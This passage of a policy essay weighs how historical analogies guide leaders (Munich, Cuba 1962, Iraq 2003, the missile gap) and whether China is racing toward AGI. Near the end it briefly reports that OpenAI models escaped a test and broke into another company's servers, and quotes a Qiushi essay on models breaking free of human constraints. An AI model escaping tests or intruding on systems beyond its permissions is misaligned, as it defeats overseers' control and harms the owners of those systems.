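The broader belief in a race with China has had more time to influence policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) calls the fear of a world dominated by China a rare belief that Trump and Biden share, and says it explains why Washington has so little interest in regulating AI. That fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden shared it and still required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The two administrations also used the race to explain opposite policies on chips. Biden's officials withheld chips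 from China to stay ahead, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify exporting them to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes.

The shared belief better explains what did not change. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that several core measures in Trump's AI policy were arguably already in outline under Biden. Both administrations wanted America to stay ahead and treated the growth of its AI industry as a matter of national security. Talk of a race may have made some options hard to suggest, as the Korean comparison did in the debate over Iraq. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai shortly after the Action Plan came out, where a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" and said it made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing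 for safety guardrails.

Officials' policies match their ideas about what kind of race it is. According to Transformer, important members of Biden's team thought AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to get it a lasting advantage. Their view resembled the Manhattan Project analogy, and they tried to deny China the means of building AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Their view is closer to the electricity analogy, and they favoured selling chips widely. This contrast is the best evidence in American AI policy that a mental picture of the technology can guide decisions.

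The sceptics' objection applies even to this evidence, because the officials' connections also matched their policies. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, Sacks was a technology investor, and Nvidia was lobbying for the policy they preferred. Several of Biden's officials came from research organisations whose funders worried about AGI. To separate the influence of beliefs from that of connections, a historian would need to find officials whose beliefs and connections favoured different policies, such as a former chip executive who expected AGI soon and wanted to stop exports.

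### Records that could settle it

Khong could test his theory because an archive had kept notes from Johnson's meetings. US law lets the public start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, which means January 2030 for Biden and January 2034 for Trump if he serves out his term. A president can restrict some categories for up to twelve years, and classified papers can take much longer. Until then, most of the evidence will come from interviews, memoirs and leaks, and the people who provide it usually want to appear to have had good reasons for their decisions.

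Drafts of the H20 restriction would be especially useful evidence. If officials had written most of it before 20 January 2025, then R1 did not cause it. If they began afterwards, and discussed DeepSeek's use of chips but not Sputnik in their papers, then R1 influenced the restriction without the analogy. The evidence that the analogy guided the decision would be stronger if officials had compared R1 to Sputnik before they settled on a response, and had then dropped options that did not fit the comparison. It would be stronger still if the comparison had persuaded someone who had opposed a measure to support it.

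Companies' internal messages could show whether executives believed their warnings about China. An executive who repeated the warnings to colleagues who needed no persuading, or who turned down profitable business because of them, was probably sincere. Lawsuits and congressional investigations sometimes make such messages public long before an archive would.

There may never be comparable records for China. The party publishes edited summaries of what Xi says at the Politburo's study sessions, but not what anyone says in reply. A historian can show that Chinese leaders have talked for decades about the lessons of the nineteenth century, and that their policies fit those lessons. But only the participants know whether anyone at those sessions used the lessons to argue for one AI policy over another.

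## When analogies mislead leaders and when they inform them

A leader who uses an analogy to guide a decision has to pick a past case worth comparing with the present, then draw the right inference from it. Psychologists have studied these two steps separately and found that people are much better at drawing the inference than at picking the case.

### How a past case comes to mind

The standard account of analogical inference is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). In this theory, an analogy matches relations, and the things they relate don't have to be alike. For example, someone who compares Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 to Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 lines up the two attacks because both cases contain the relation "attacked". Iraq then corresponds to Germany as the attacker, and Kuwait to Poland as the country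 attacked, even though Kuwait and Poland have little else in common.

The person may also believe that Germany attacked Poland because nobody had resisted its earlier demands. This belief links two statements causally, and people prefer to match systems of linked statements over isolated resemblances, a preference Gentner calls systematicity. A statement that is part of the system in the source but missing from the target becomes a candidate inference. In this case, the inference is that Iraq will go on to attack other countries, as Germany did.

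Such an inference can be wrong even when the two cases match closely. In an encyclopedia article, *Analogy* (2025), Gentner lists three checks. The inference must fit the match consistently, must not contradict what people already know about the target, and should bear on the goal of the person making it. Someone who knows nothing about Iraq can make the first check but not the second.

Leaders can only use a past case if it comes to mind, and that depends heavily on surface similarity. In early experiments, people memorised stories and then read new ones. The new stories mostly reminded them of earlier ones with similar characters and settings, and they missed those in which the same causes were at work. Critics objected that nobody learns about the world by memorising stories in a laboratory, and found that people produced many more analogies when they had to persuade someone. But those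 people may have made up parallels to suit the task rather than remembered them.

In 2015, Trench and Minervino tested how surface similarity affects people's use of analogies, using popular films that their participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant read about a situation with the same underlying plot as one of the films and had to make an argument using an analogy. Gentner reports that 70 percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it didn't.

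Choosing an analogy by surface similarity is often good enough, because things that look alike tend to work alike. Experts also get better at remembering cases that are similar only in structure. But a Communist rival's unexpected technical success will remind Americans of Sputnik whatever its cause. A more instructive case might involve no Communists, rockets or surprise, so leaders would not think of it.

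Surface details can also change what people recommend. Thomas Gilovich showed this in three small studies in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players, and gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. In the third study, 42 political science students advised on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The details were irrelevant to what the United States should do, but students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention. Ghilani and colleagues note that the students did not consciously see the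 crisis as more like one war than the other. The study shows that the effect can occur, but it had too few students to show how large the effect usually is.

Vividness and personal experience also affect which events leaders learn from, though neither makes an event a better guide to the present. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people learn most from events they lived through, especially early in adult life, and from events with large consequences for their country. Blair and colleagues cite later evidence that people give too much weight to recent events and to failures.

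Some leaders are less limited in this way than others. Dyson and Preston (2006), in *Individual Characteristics of Political Leaders and the Use of Analogy*, compared leaders' policy expertise and conceptual complexity (roughly, how readily a person sees several sides of an issue) with the sophistication and sources of their analogies. Leaders low in complexity mostly used unsophisticated analogies, all from their own generation and culture, while leaders high in complexity used more sophisticated ones from a wider range of cases. Expertise made less difference. Experts drew on personal experience only slightly more than others did, and both groups relied mainly on events that everybody knew. Shared public memory may therefore matter more than Jervis's emphasis on personal experience suggests.

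Dyson and Preston measured how leaders used history, not whether their decisions turned out well. Researchers usually score conceptual complexity from a leader's own words, so it is not very surprising that leaders who speak with more nuance make more nuanced comparisons.

### Who was Bush, if Saddam was Hitler?

When people are given a past case, they compare it with the present quite carefully. For *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) surveyed 122 students in Los Angeles on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. They asked the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President George H. W. Bush.

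Spellman and Holyoak analysed the answers of the 42 students who knew enough history to give usable ones. Twenty-one matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and today's United States with the United States of the 1940s, while 13 matched Bush with Winston Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only the other eight did not pair the leader with his own country. The students' other answers varied to fit these matches. Among those who gave an answer for Saudi Arabia, half of the students who had matched the United States with its earlier self chose Britain. None of those who had already used Britain for the United States did so, and most of them chose France.

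In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Among the 50 students whose answers Spellman and Holyoak could classify, 88 percent again kept leader and country together, including most of those whose history was written to separate them. But the histories influenced whether students saw Bush as Churchill or Roosevelt, and they tended to choose the one they had read more about.

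These students were reasoning consistently from a comparison that someone else had given them, but that does not show the comparison was sound. An adviser could influence the conclusion by telling a true story selectively. A president who sees himself as Churchill may think his task is to stand firm before others do, while one who sees himself as Roosevelt may put more weight on supplying allies. Spellman and Holyoak write that it would be no great exaggeration to say the United States went to war over an analogy. Their experiments did not test that claim, and Taylor and Rourke's analysis gives reason to doubt it, since party and ideology mattered more than analogies in the congressional vote.

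### The complaint of May and Jervis

In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May wrote that "policy makers ordinarily use history badly". As Blair and colleagues summarise his argument, officials accept the first comparison that comes to mind without testing whether it applies.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) gives an example from outside foreign policy. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the port of Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

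Jervis complained that people remember which policy a government followed and how things ended, and assume that the policy caused the outcome. Because they do not ask what else was necessary for that outcome, their lessons are "superficial and overgeneralized". They also seldom compare several past cases before choosing the one that seems most helpful.

The Munich analogy can mislead leaders even though its lesson, that democracies should stand firm against aggressors, may be right about 1938. Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, judges that the Czech army, behind its fortifications and with British and French help, could probably have defeated a German invasion. Some of Hitler's senior commanders were also thinking of removing him if the democracies stood firm. Firmness therefore had a good chance of working. Later leaders left out these conditions and applied the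 lesson to every totalitarian state.

Americans then drew a nearly opposite lesson from their defeat in Vietnam. In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger proposed six tests for using force: vital interests had to be at stake, the government had to fight to win, it had to have clear objectives and forces that matched them, the public and Congress had to support it, and every alternative had to have failed. Record points out that no American war except the Second World War has met all six. Critics of the tests argued that waiting for the last resort was the mistake the democracies had made with Hitler.

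May and Jervis worked from cases, and historians write more about disasters than about decisions that went smoothly. An analogy that helped an official avoid trouble may never be written about. Their work and Khong's study of Vietnam show convincingly how analogies mislead officials, but they cannot show how often this happens. Record, despite his title, accepts that analogies can usefully inform policy.

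### How far a lesson changes predictions

Experiments on the public suggest that reading about a past event changes people's predictions only slightly. Ghilani and colleagues first ran two studies on Versailles and Munich, then tried other events. In the third study, 361 mostly Belgian and French participants read about the 1998 American strikes on al-Qaeda. Some read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and others read that they had prevented something worse. All then predicted how well Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State would go.

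The first group was more pessimistic, by about four points on a scale from −100 to 100. This was the only one of the four studies with a clear overall effect, but the paper's table of unadjusted averages puts the two groups in the opposite order. In the fourth study, 397 people were told that an independence referendum had played either a major or a minor part in causing the Kosovo War. Which version they were told made no difference to what they expected in Catalonia after its 2017 referendum.

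Across the four studies, which had 1,282 participants in total, the average effect was small (−0.08 standard deviations) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A negative effect means predictions moved in the direction the lesson implied. Among people well below average in knowledge of the present situation, the effect was −0.24, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Among those equally far above average, it was 0.06, or practically nothing.

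People in these studies mostly rated their own knowledge, and the ratings included their interest in the news. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so some other difference between the groups might explain the result. In the fourth study, which added true-or-false questions about the facts, knowledge made no difference. In the third study, people who thought the two military campaigns were not really alike were influenced as much as those who thought they were, which is also a little worrying.

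Case studies suggest that analogies affect officials more than these results might imply, given how much officials usually know about current affairs. Ghilani and colleagues wonder whether very knowledgeable people rely on analogies as much as ignorant people do, but they looked for this pattern in their data and did not find it. A simpler explanation is that an official can know a lot about world politics and very little about the country in question.

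### Germany as the model for Iraq

American officials in 2003 knew much more about the Second World War than about Iraq. David and Prémont's *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003* lists thirteen historical comparisons that members of George W. Bush's administration made in speeches, memos or memoirs. The prevailing comparison was to the occupation of Germany after 1945, often paired with that of Japan. Noah Feldman, a legal scholar who advised the occupation of Iraq, remembered that on a flight to Baghdad that spring, every colleague who was awake was reading a new book about Germany and Japan rather than anything about Iraq.

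Paul Bremer, who took charge of the occupation of Iraq in May 2003, called himself "the MacArthur of Baghdad", after the American general who ran occupied Japan. Within two weeks he had barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from government jobs and dissolved the army. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, compared the ban to the removal of Nazis from German public life. According to George Tenet, then director of the CIA, Paul Wolfowitz and others at the Pentagon thought one could simply replace the word "Baathist" with "Nazi". The two orders removed many experienced administrators from government and left several hundred thousand men with military training out of work and angry. An insurgency grew over the following months.

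Germany and Iraq both had a defeated dictator, a ruling party and an American administrator, but Iraq lacked most of the conditions that made the occupation of Germany succeed. When Germany surrendered after years of total war, more than a million and a half American soldiers were in the country. The United States had about a tenth as many in Iraq. Many Germans also had a reason to cooperate, because they preferred an American occupation to a Soviet one. In Iraq, the Sunni minority had dominated Saddam's state, so a purge of his party looked to many Sunnis like a purge of their community. Tenet says he warned the White House that an American administrator might have worked after a world war against the Nazis, but would work no better in Iraq than the French had in Algeria.

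David and Prémont argue that the rebuilding of Germany appealed to officials as an analogy partly because it had succeeded. Vietnam had ended in defeat, and Rumsfeld thought the Balkans and Afghanistan were going badly. Few other American attempts to rebuild a country had worked. But choosing a past case because it turned out well gives no reason to expect the same result unless the causes of that result are also present.

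The analogy also helped officials explain away bad news. Rumsfeld compared the looting in Iraq to the looting of Bremen in 1945, and the remaining fighters to the Nazi "dead-enders" of that year. The occupation authority published a table in which Iraq was ahead of Germany on nearly every count. Iraq had a central bank after two months, compared with three years in Germany, and full sovereignty after one year, compared with ten. The authority treated speed as success, although Germany's slow progress may have been one reason its institutions lasted.

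Most people who have studied the occupation agree that dissolving the army and purging the party did serious harm. It is less certain that the German analogy caused these decisions. The evidence is fairly good for the purge, since Rumsfeld, Bremer and Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, all drew the parallel. But Iraqi exiles had also been demanding a purge, and Bremer could argue that the army had already gone home. Officials who were really following the German model would have sent far more troops. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs by people with reputations to repair, including Tenet, and David and Prémont say it is too early to be confident about which factors were decisive.

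### The missile crisis of 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of leaders using history well. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers met for almost two weeks, and he secretly recorded many of the meetings. At first Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites without warning.

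George Ball, who would later oppose sending more troops to Vietnam, objected that a surprise attack on the missiles in Cuba would be like Pearl Harbor, with the United States in the role of Japan. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took up the comparison. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, thought it was foolish, because the president had publicly warned the Soviets in September not to put such missiles there, while nobody had warned the sailors at Pearl Harbor. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, told the president that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich.

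The president was thinking of another case, the outbreak of the First World War. He had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how European governments stumbled into that war, and his brother later wrote that he was determined not to repeat their miscalculations. He also remembered the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, which had taught him to question confident military advice. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

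The decision looks even better now than it did then. The Soviets had more than 40,000 troops on the island, several times the American estimate, and had also brought short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. An air strike might well have been followed by an invasion, which could have led to nuclear war.

This case is better documented than Iraq because the recordings show officials using the analogies in private, before the president had decided. It is harder to say how much the analogies helped. The air force could not promise to destroy all the missiles, which was a good reason for caution even without the analogies. Robert Kennedy's memoir also makes him sound more consistently cautious than the recordings do, since on the first day he wondered aloud about finding a pretext for an invasion. Nor does the good outcome prove that the analogies were sound. Pearl Harbor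 was a weak guide to what the Soviets would do, much as Acheson said, but it had moral force and made the advisers consider how a surprise attack would look to everyone else. Blair and colleagues, citing Dominic Tierney's study of the crisis, likewise distinguish analogies that affect moral judgement from those that affect expectations of success.

Kennedy's analogies also supported different courses of action. Munich illustrated the danger of weakness, August 1914 the danger of losing control, and Pearl Harbor the danger of acting dishonourably. The blockade was a compromise that took account of all three. Truman's main analogy in 1950 was the 1930s, which illustrated only the danger of weakness.

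Learning about a past case can also loosen a fixed belief without recommending any policy. Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues (2025) tested this with Jewish Israelis in *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*. In the first of four experiments, 178 people watched a three-minute film about either the peace process in Northern Ireland or tourism in Belfast. Across the experiments, those who learned about the peace process were generally more likely to believe that conflicts can change and less likely to think their own was unique. They did not become more hopeful, and their support for concessions did not consistently rise. Telling participants at the start that the two conflicts were alike did not work, and the approach was more effective when the researchers let them notice the parallel themselves.

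### Forecasting with structured analogies

Green and Armstrong tested whether a simple procedure could make analogies more useful. They asked experts to list as many past cases as they could, describe how each was like and unlike the present one, and rate the similarity from 0 to 10. The experts also said which of several possible outcomes each case pointed to. Following a fixed rule, an administrator then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast.

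Green and Armstrong retell a related story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He was on a team designing a school course, which its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a member with experience of such projects to think of similar ones. The man recalled that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own forecast. The team took eight years to finish the course.

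In the test, experts read short, disguised accounts of eight real conflicts and predicted how each ended. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time.

| Forecasts | Percent correct, averaged over the conflicts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28 |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32 |
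| Structured analogies, all | 46 |
| Structured analogies, expert thought of only one case | 38 |
| Structured analogies, expert thought of two or more | 56 |

The procedure did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts, though it was wrong more than half the time. Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time, but they made only 23 forecasts. In the 22 cases where experts made a prediction that contradicted their own analogies, they were right 25 percent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Averaging all of an expert's analogies did worse than relying on the most similar one.

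Green and Armstrong tested only eight conflicts, and only the dispute over the dam was between states. They did not assign all the experts to the methods at random. Experts who could think of several past cases may already have been better forecasters, so asking others to list more cases might not help as much as the table suggests. The forecasters also had a list of possible outcomes, which a president facing something new does not have.

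### What makes an analogy more likely to help

Forecasting research and history both give some support to comparing several past cases. Green and Armstrong's forecasts were better when experts had more than one case to consider, and Kennedy's advisers had several that pointed to different conclusions. Bush's officials had thirteen, but David and Prémont find that they used most of the others to confirm their choice of Germany. Comparing several cases helps only if officials let at least one count against the policy they prefer.

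The advice to examine causes rests mostly on the case studies of May and Jervis, and Richard Neustadt and May later turned it into a procedure for officials. One experiment also supports it. Green and Armstrong describe a 1994 study in which 123 people estimated how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Estimates were less over-optimistic among those who first recalled similar tasks, especially if they explained how the past tasks related to the present one. About twice as many people finished within their estimate when they had recalled past tasks as when they had not. A student knows much more about his past assignments than a president knows about the causes of a war, so the benefit may be smaller in foreign policy.

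In the experiments by Ghilani and colleagues, people who knew more about the present case were harder to sway, and a lack of such knowledge did obvious damage in Iraq. But people who are hard to sway can still be wrong. Green's *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices and found that the experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than chance. An official who knows China well may be right to ignore a bad analogy and still have a poor idea of what Beijing will do next.

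The evidence for allowing dissent comes almost entirely from case studies. Green and Armstrong found that experts who discussed the conflicts with others were right 42 percent of the time, against 44 percent for those who worked alone. That result is weak evidence about dissent, because nobody was assigned to disagree and the experts chose whom to talk to. In 1962 Ball's objection helped change the discussion while Kennedy was still undecided. In July 1965 Johnson also let Ball argue his case at length, but still sent the troops.

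## Whether the rival is really racing

The Sputnik, Manhattan Project and Cold War analogies all assume that a rival is pursuing the same goal. American experts have wrongly assumed this at least twice, and they have also wrongly assumed that a rival was not racing. Leaders who believe they are in a race usually know much less about the other side than Kennedy did in October 1962, when he had photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

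### The German bomb

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier and kept the idea quiet. He now feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had largely written, warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had a strong chemical industry and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, and its army started a uranium programme that September.

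The German programme stayed small. In June 1942 Heisenberg and other physicists discussed it with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who understood that a bomb would take three or four years. That was too late for the war the Nazis expected to fight, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons, so they decided against a crash effort just as the Americans were starting theirs. The physicists kept trying to build a reactor, but the last one, which American troops found in a cave at Haigerloch in April 1945, never sustained a chain reaction.

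The Americans learned most of this before the war ended. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist the army had sent to Europe to investigate Germany's nuclear program, read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. He concluded that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued at full speed.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. By his account, he was shocked in March 1944 to hear General Groves say over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He published this account forty years later, so Groves's exact words are uncertain. Late in 1944 the head of his team told him that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected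 him of planning to spy for Moscow, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He later said that others had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and later launched Sputnik on the same type of rocket. In November the Gaither Report, written by an expert panel, warned Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Without those bombers, the United States could not retaliate, and Moscow could attack or blackmail it.

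Daniel Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation as a young analyst in 1958 and worked seventy-hour weeks on this problem. He doubted he would live to collect a pension, so he did not join the pension scheme. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls secret estimates that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs perhaps as early as 1959, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960.

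By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the missile gap favored the United States. Ellsberg says the Soviets had exactly four missiles, all at one site, and the Americans about forty. The declassified intelligence estimate from that month gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still a small fraction of the forecast. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had also worked out how many missiles the Soviets could build if they tried, and many people took this as a forecast of how many they would build. Army and Navy intelligence officers disagreed but had little influence. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest figures.

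Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, compares Szilard and Ellsberg. Both men hated nuclear weapons, and both helped speed up their development because they were sure a totalitarian rival was ahead. Belfield worries that people who fear advanced AI could be drawn into building it in the same way. He advises them to find out whether there is a race before joining it, to be wary when others stress secrecy, and not to give up their influence as experts too easily.

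He and Christian Ruhl put the argument more cautiously in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They accept that some sprints are justified, and that the scientists of 1942 were "surely right" given how little they knew about Germany. On that view, the mistakes were learning so little for two years and then changing nothing once the truth was known. Similarly, Kennedy's administration knew by autumn 1961 that there was no missile gap, but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

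The harm done by the two mistakes is harder to estimate. Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the expense. But Stalin had approved a small atomic project by early 1943, and both superpowers were already developing ICBMs before anyone spoke of a missile gap.

### Two programmes the Americans underestimated

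The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before Truman announced the test, the CIA was still circulating a forecast that the Soviets would have a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. Groves had expected them to need much longer. American officials thought the Soviets were short of uranium, and did not know how much information Soviet spies had stolen. Several physicists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviets would need about five years, which was nearly right. The surprise helped to persuade Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb four months later.

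The other case is the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that banned them. The Soviets then expanded their programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that looked like a civilian drug industry. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

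The Soviets apparently repeated the mistake of 1942 by racing a rival that wasn't racing. They continued their biological weapons programme partly because they assumed that the Americans were also cheating, when Nixon had shut down the American programme. The Americans, meanwhile, did not notice that the Soviets were continuing.

Two false alarms and two missed programmes are too few to show how often fears of a race are wrong. Writers remember these cases because the errors were dramatic. Nobody has made a full list of occasions when a government thought a rival was racing, and correct judgements, such as Britain's view before 1914 that Germany was building a battle fleet against it, attract less comment. The count also depends on who chooses the cases. Belfield would add the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates ran to hundreds of long-range Soviet bombers and the Soviets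 had about thirty of one feared type. Even in a random sample, two false alarms in four cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent. All four cases also involve secret weapons programmes in or around the Cold War, so they are not independent.

The historical cases are more useful for showing how the errors happened. In 1939 and 1958, Americans knew what a rival could do and assumed it was doing it. In 1949 and after 1972, they saw little evidence of a programme and assumed it was small or distant. A judgement about China could go wrong either way.

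### Signs that China is racing

Chinese companies and the Chinese state may not want the same thing. Several of the companies say they are trying to build AGI. Transformer lists the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba among those with that ambition, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. Some Chinese developers now also talk about AI that improves itself, the step that believers in a decisive advantage care about most. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

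Founders say such things partly to attract investors and staff, as American founders do. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool for many industries more than a system that surpasses humans. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

The state has spent heavily too. In 2024 it launched the third round of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. China's total is larger than that of Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. However, published estimates for China differ by a factor of fifteen, and much of the country's capacity runs ordinary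 websites and office software.

Chinese officials often discuss AI in competitive terms. Xi has spoken of winning superiority in AI and seizing the high ground. In a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading society, Zhou Li wrote that every major country regards AI as a key field for seizing the commanding heights of future development. He cited Chinese models' rankings, such as fourth out of 189 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and concluded that the gap with the United States was narrowing. But most of this language would fit a contest over factories and exports just as well as a race to AGI.

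### Signs that it is not

The Chinese government's plans are mostly about using AI. The publication Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the "AI Plus" plan. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Some eminent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that a truly general AI would have to act in the physical world.

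China's largest data centers also have far less computing power than the largest American one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a November 2026 study for Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of them, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their margin of error, from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, puts the share between roughly 3 and 12 percent. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed this one.

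This gap is better evidence of what China can build than of what it wants. American export controls limit the chips that Huawei can make. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory is one of the main causes. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. China might therefore have much the same data centres as it has now even if its government were desperate to win.

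How Beijing uses the chips it can get is better evidence of its aims. It has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project, and it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 when Washington allowed the sale. A leader who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world within a few years would probably have bought every H200 available. Chinese companies also publish the weights of their best models, which a state racing in secret would probably not allow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that by the same standard Washington is not fully committed to a race either, because it agreed to sell China the H200.

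### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. One sentence, which attracted attention abroad, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that AI might develop unintended goals during an "intelligence explosion", and that this could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November.

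Most of the essay is about more familiar problems, such as faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and the small share of AI companies that are in poor countries. The author also complains that "certain countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The final part proposes shared safety tools, red lines, and cooperation that begins with uncontroversial matters like disaster relief, but it does not propose slowing down. Some readers take the essay as the journal's opinion, not as a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence.

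The essay had precedents. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's servers, Zhong Yan wrote on the *Qiushi* website that loss of control was a real risk, but that the answer was by no means to stop developing AI. The government's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise describes Chinese policymakers as preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about. Zeng Yi, a Chinese specialist in AI ethics, went further, telling People's Daily (2026) that an AI arms race would do incalculable harm and that it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe.

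These warnings make it harder to argue that nobody in Beijing takes the danger seriously. They are weaker evidence that China is not racing, since American executives have issued similar warnings for years while building as fast as they could.

### A fiction, a secret or a prophecy

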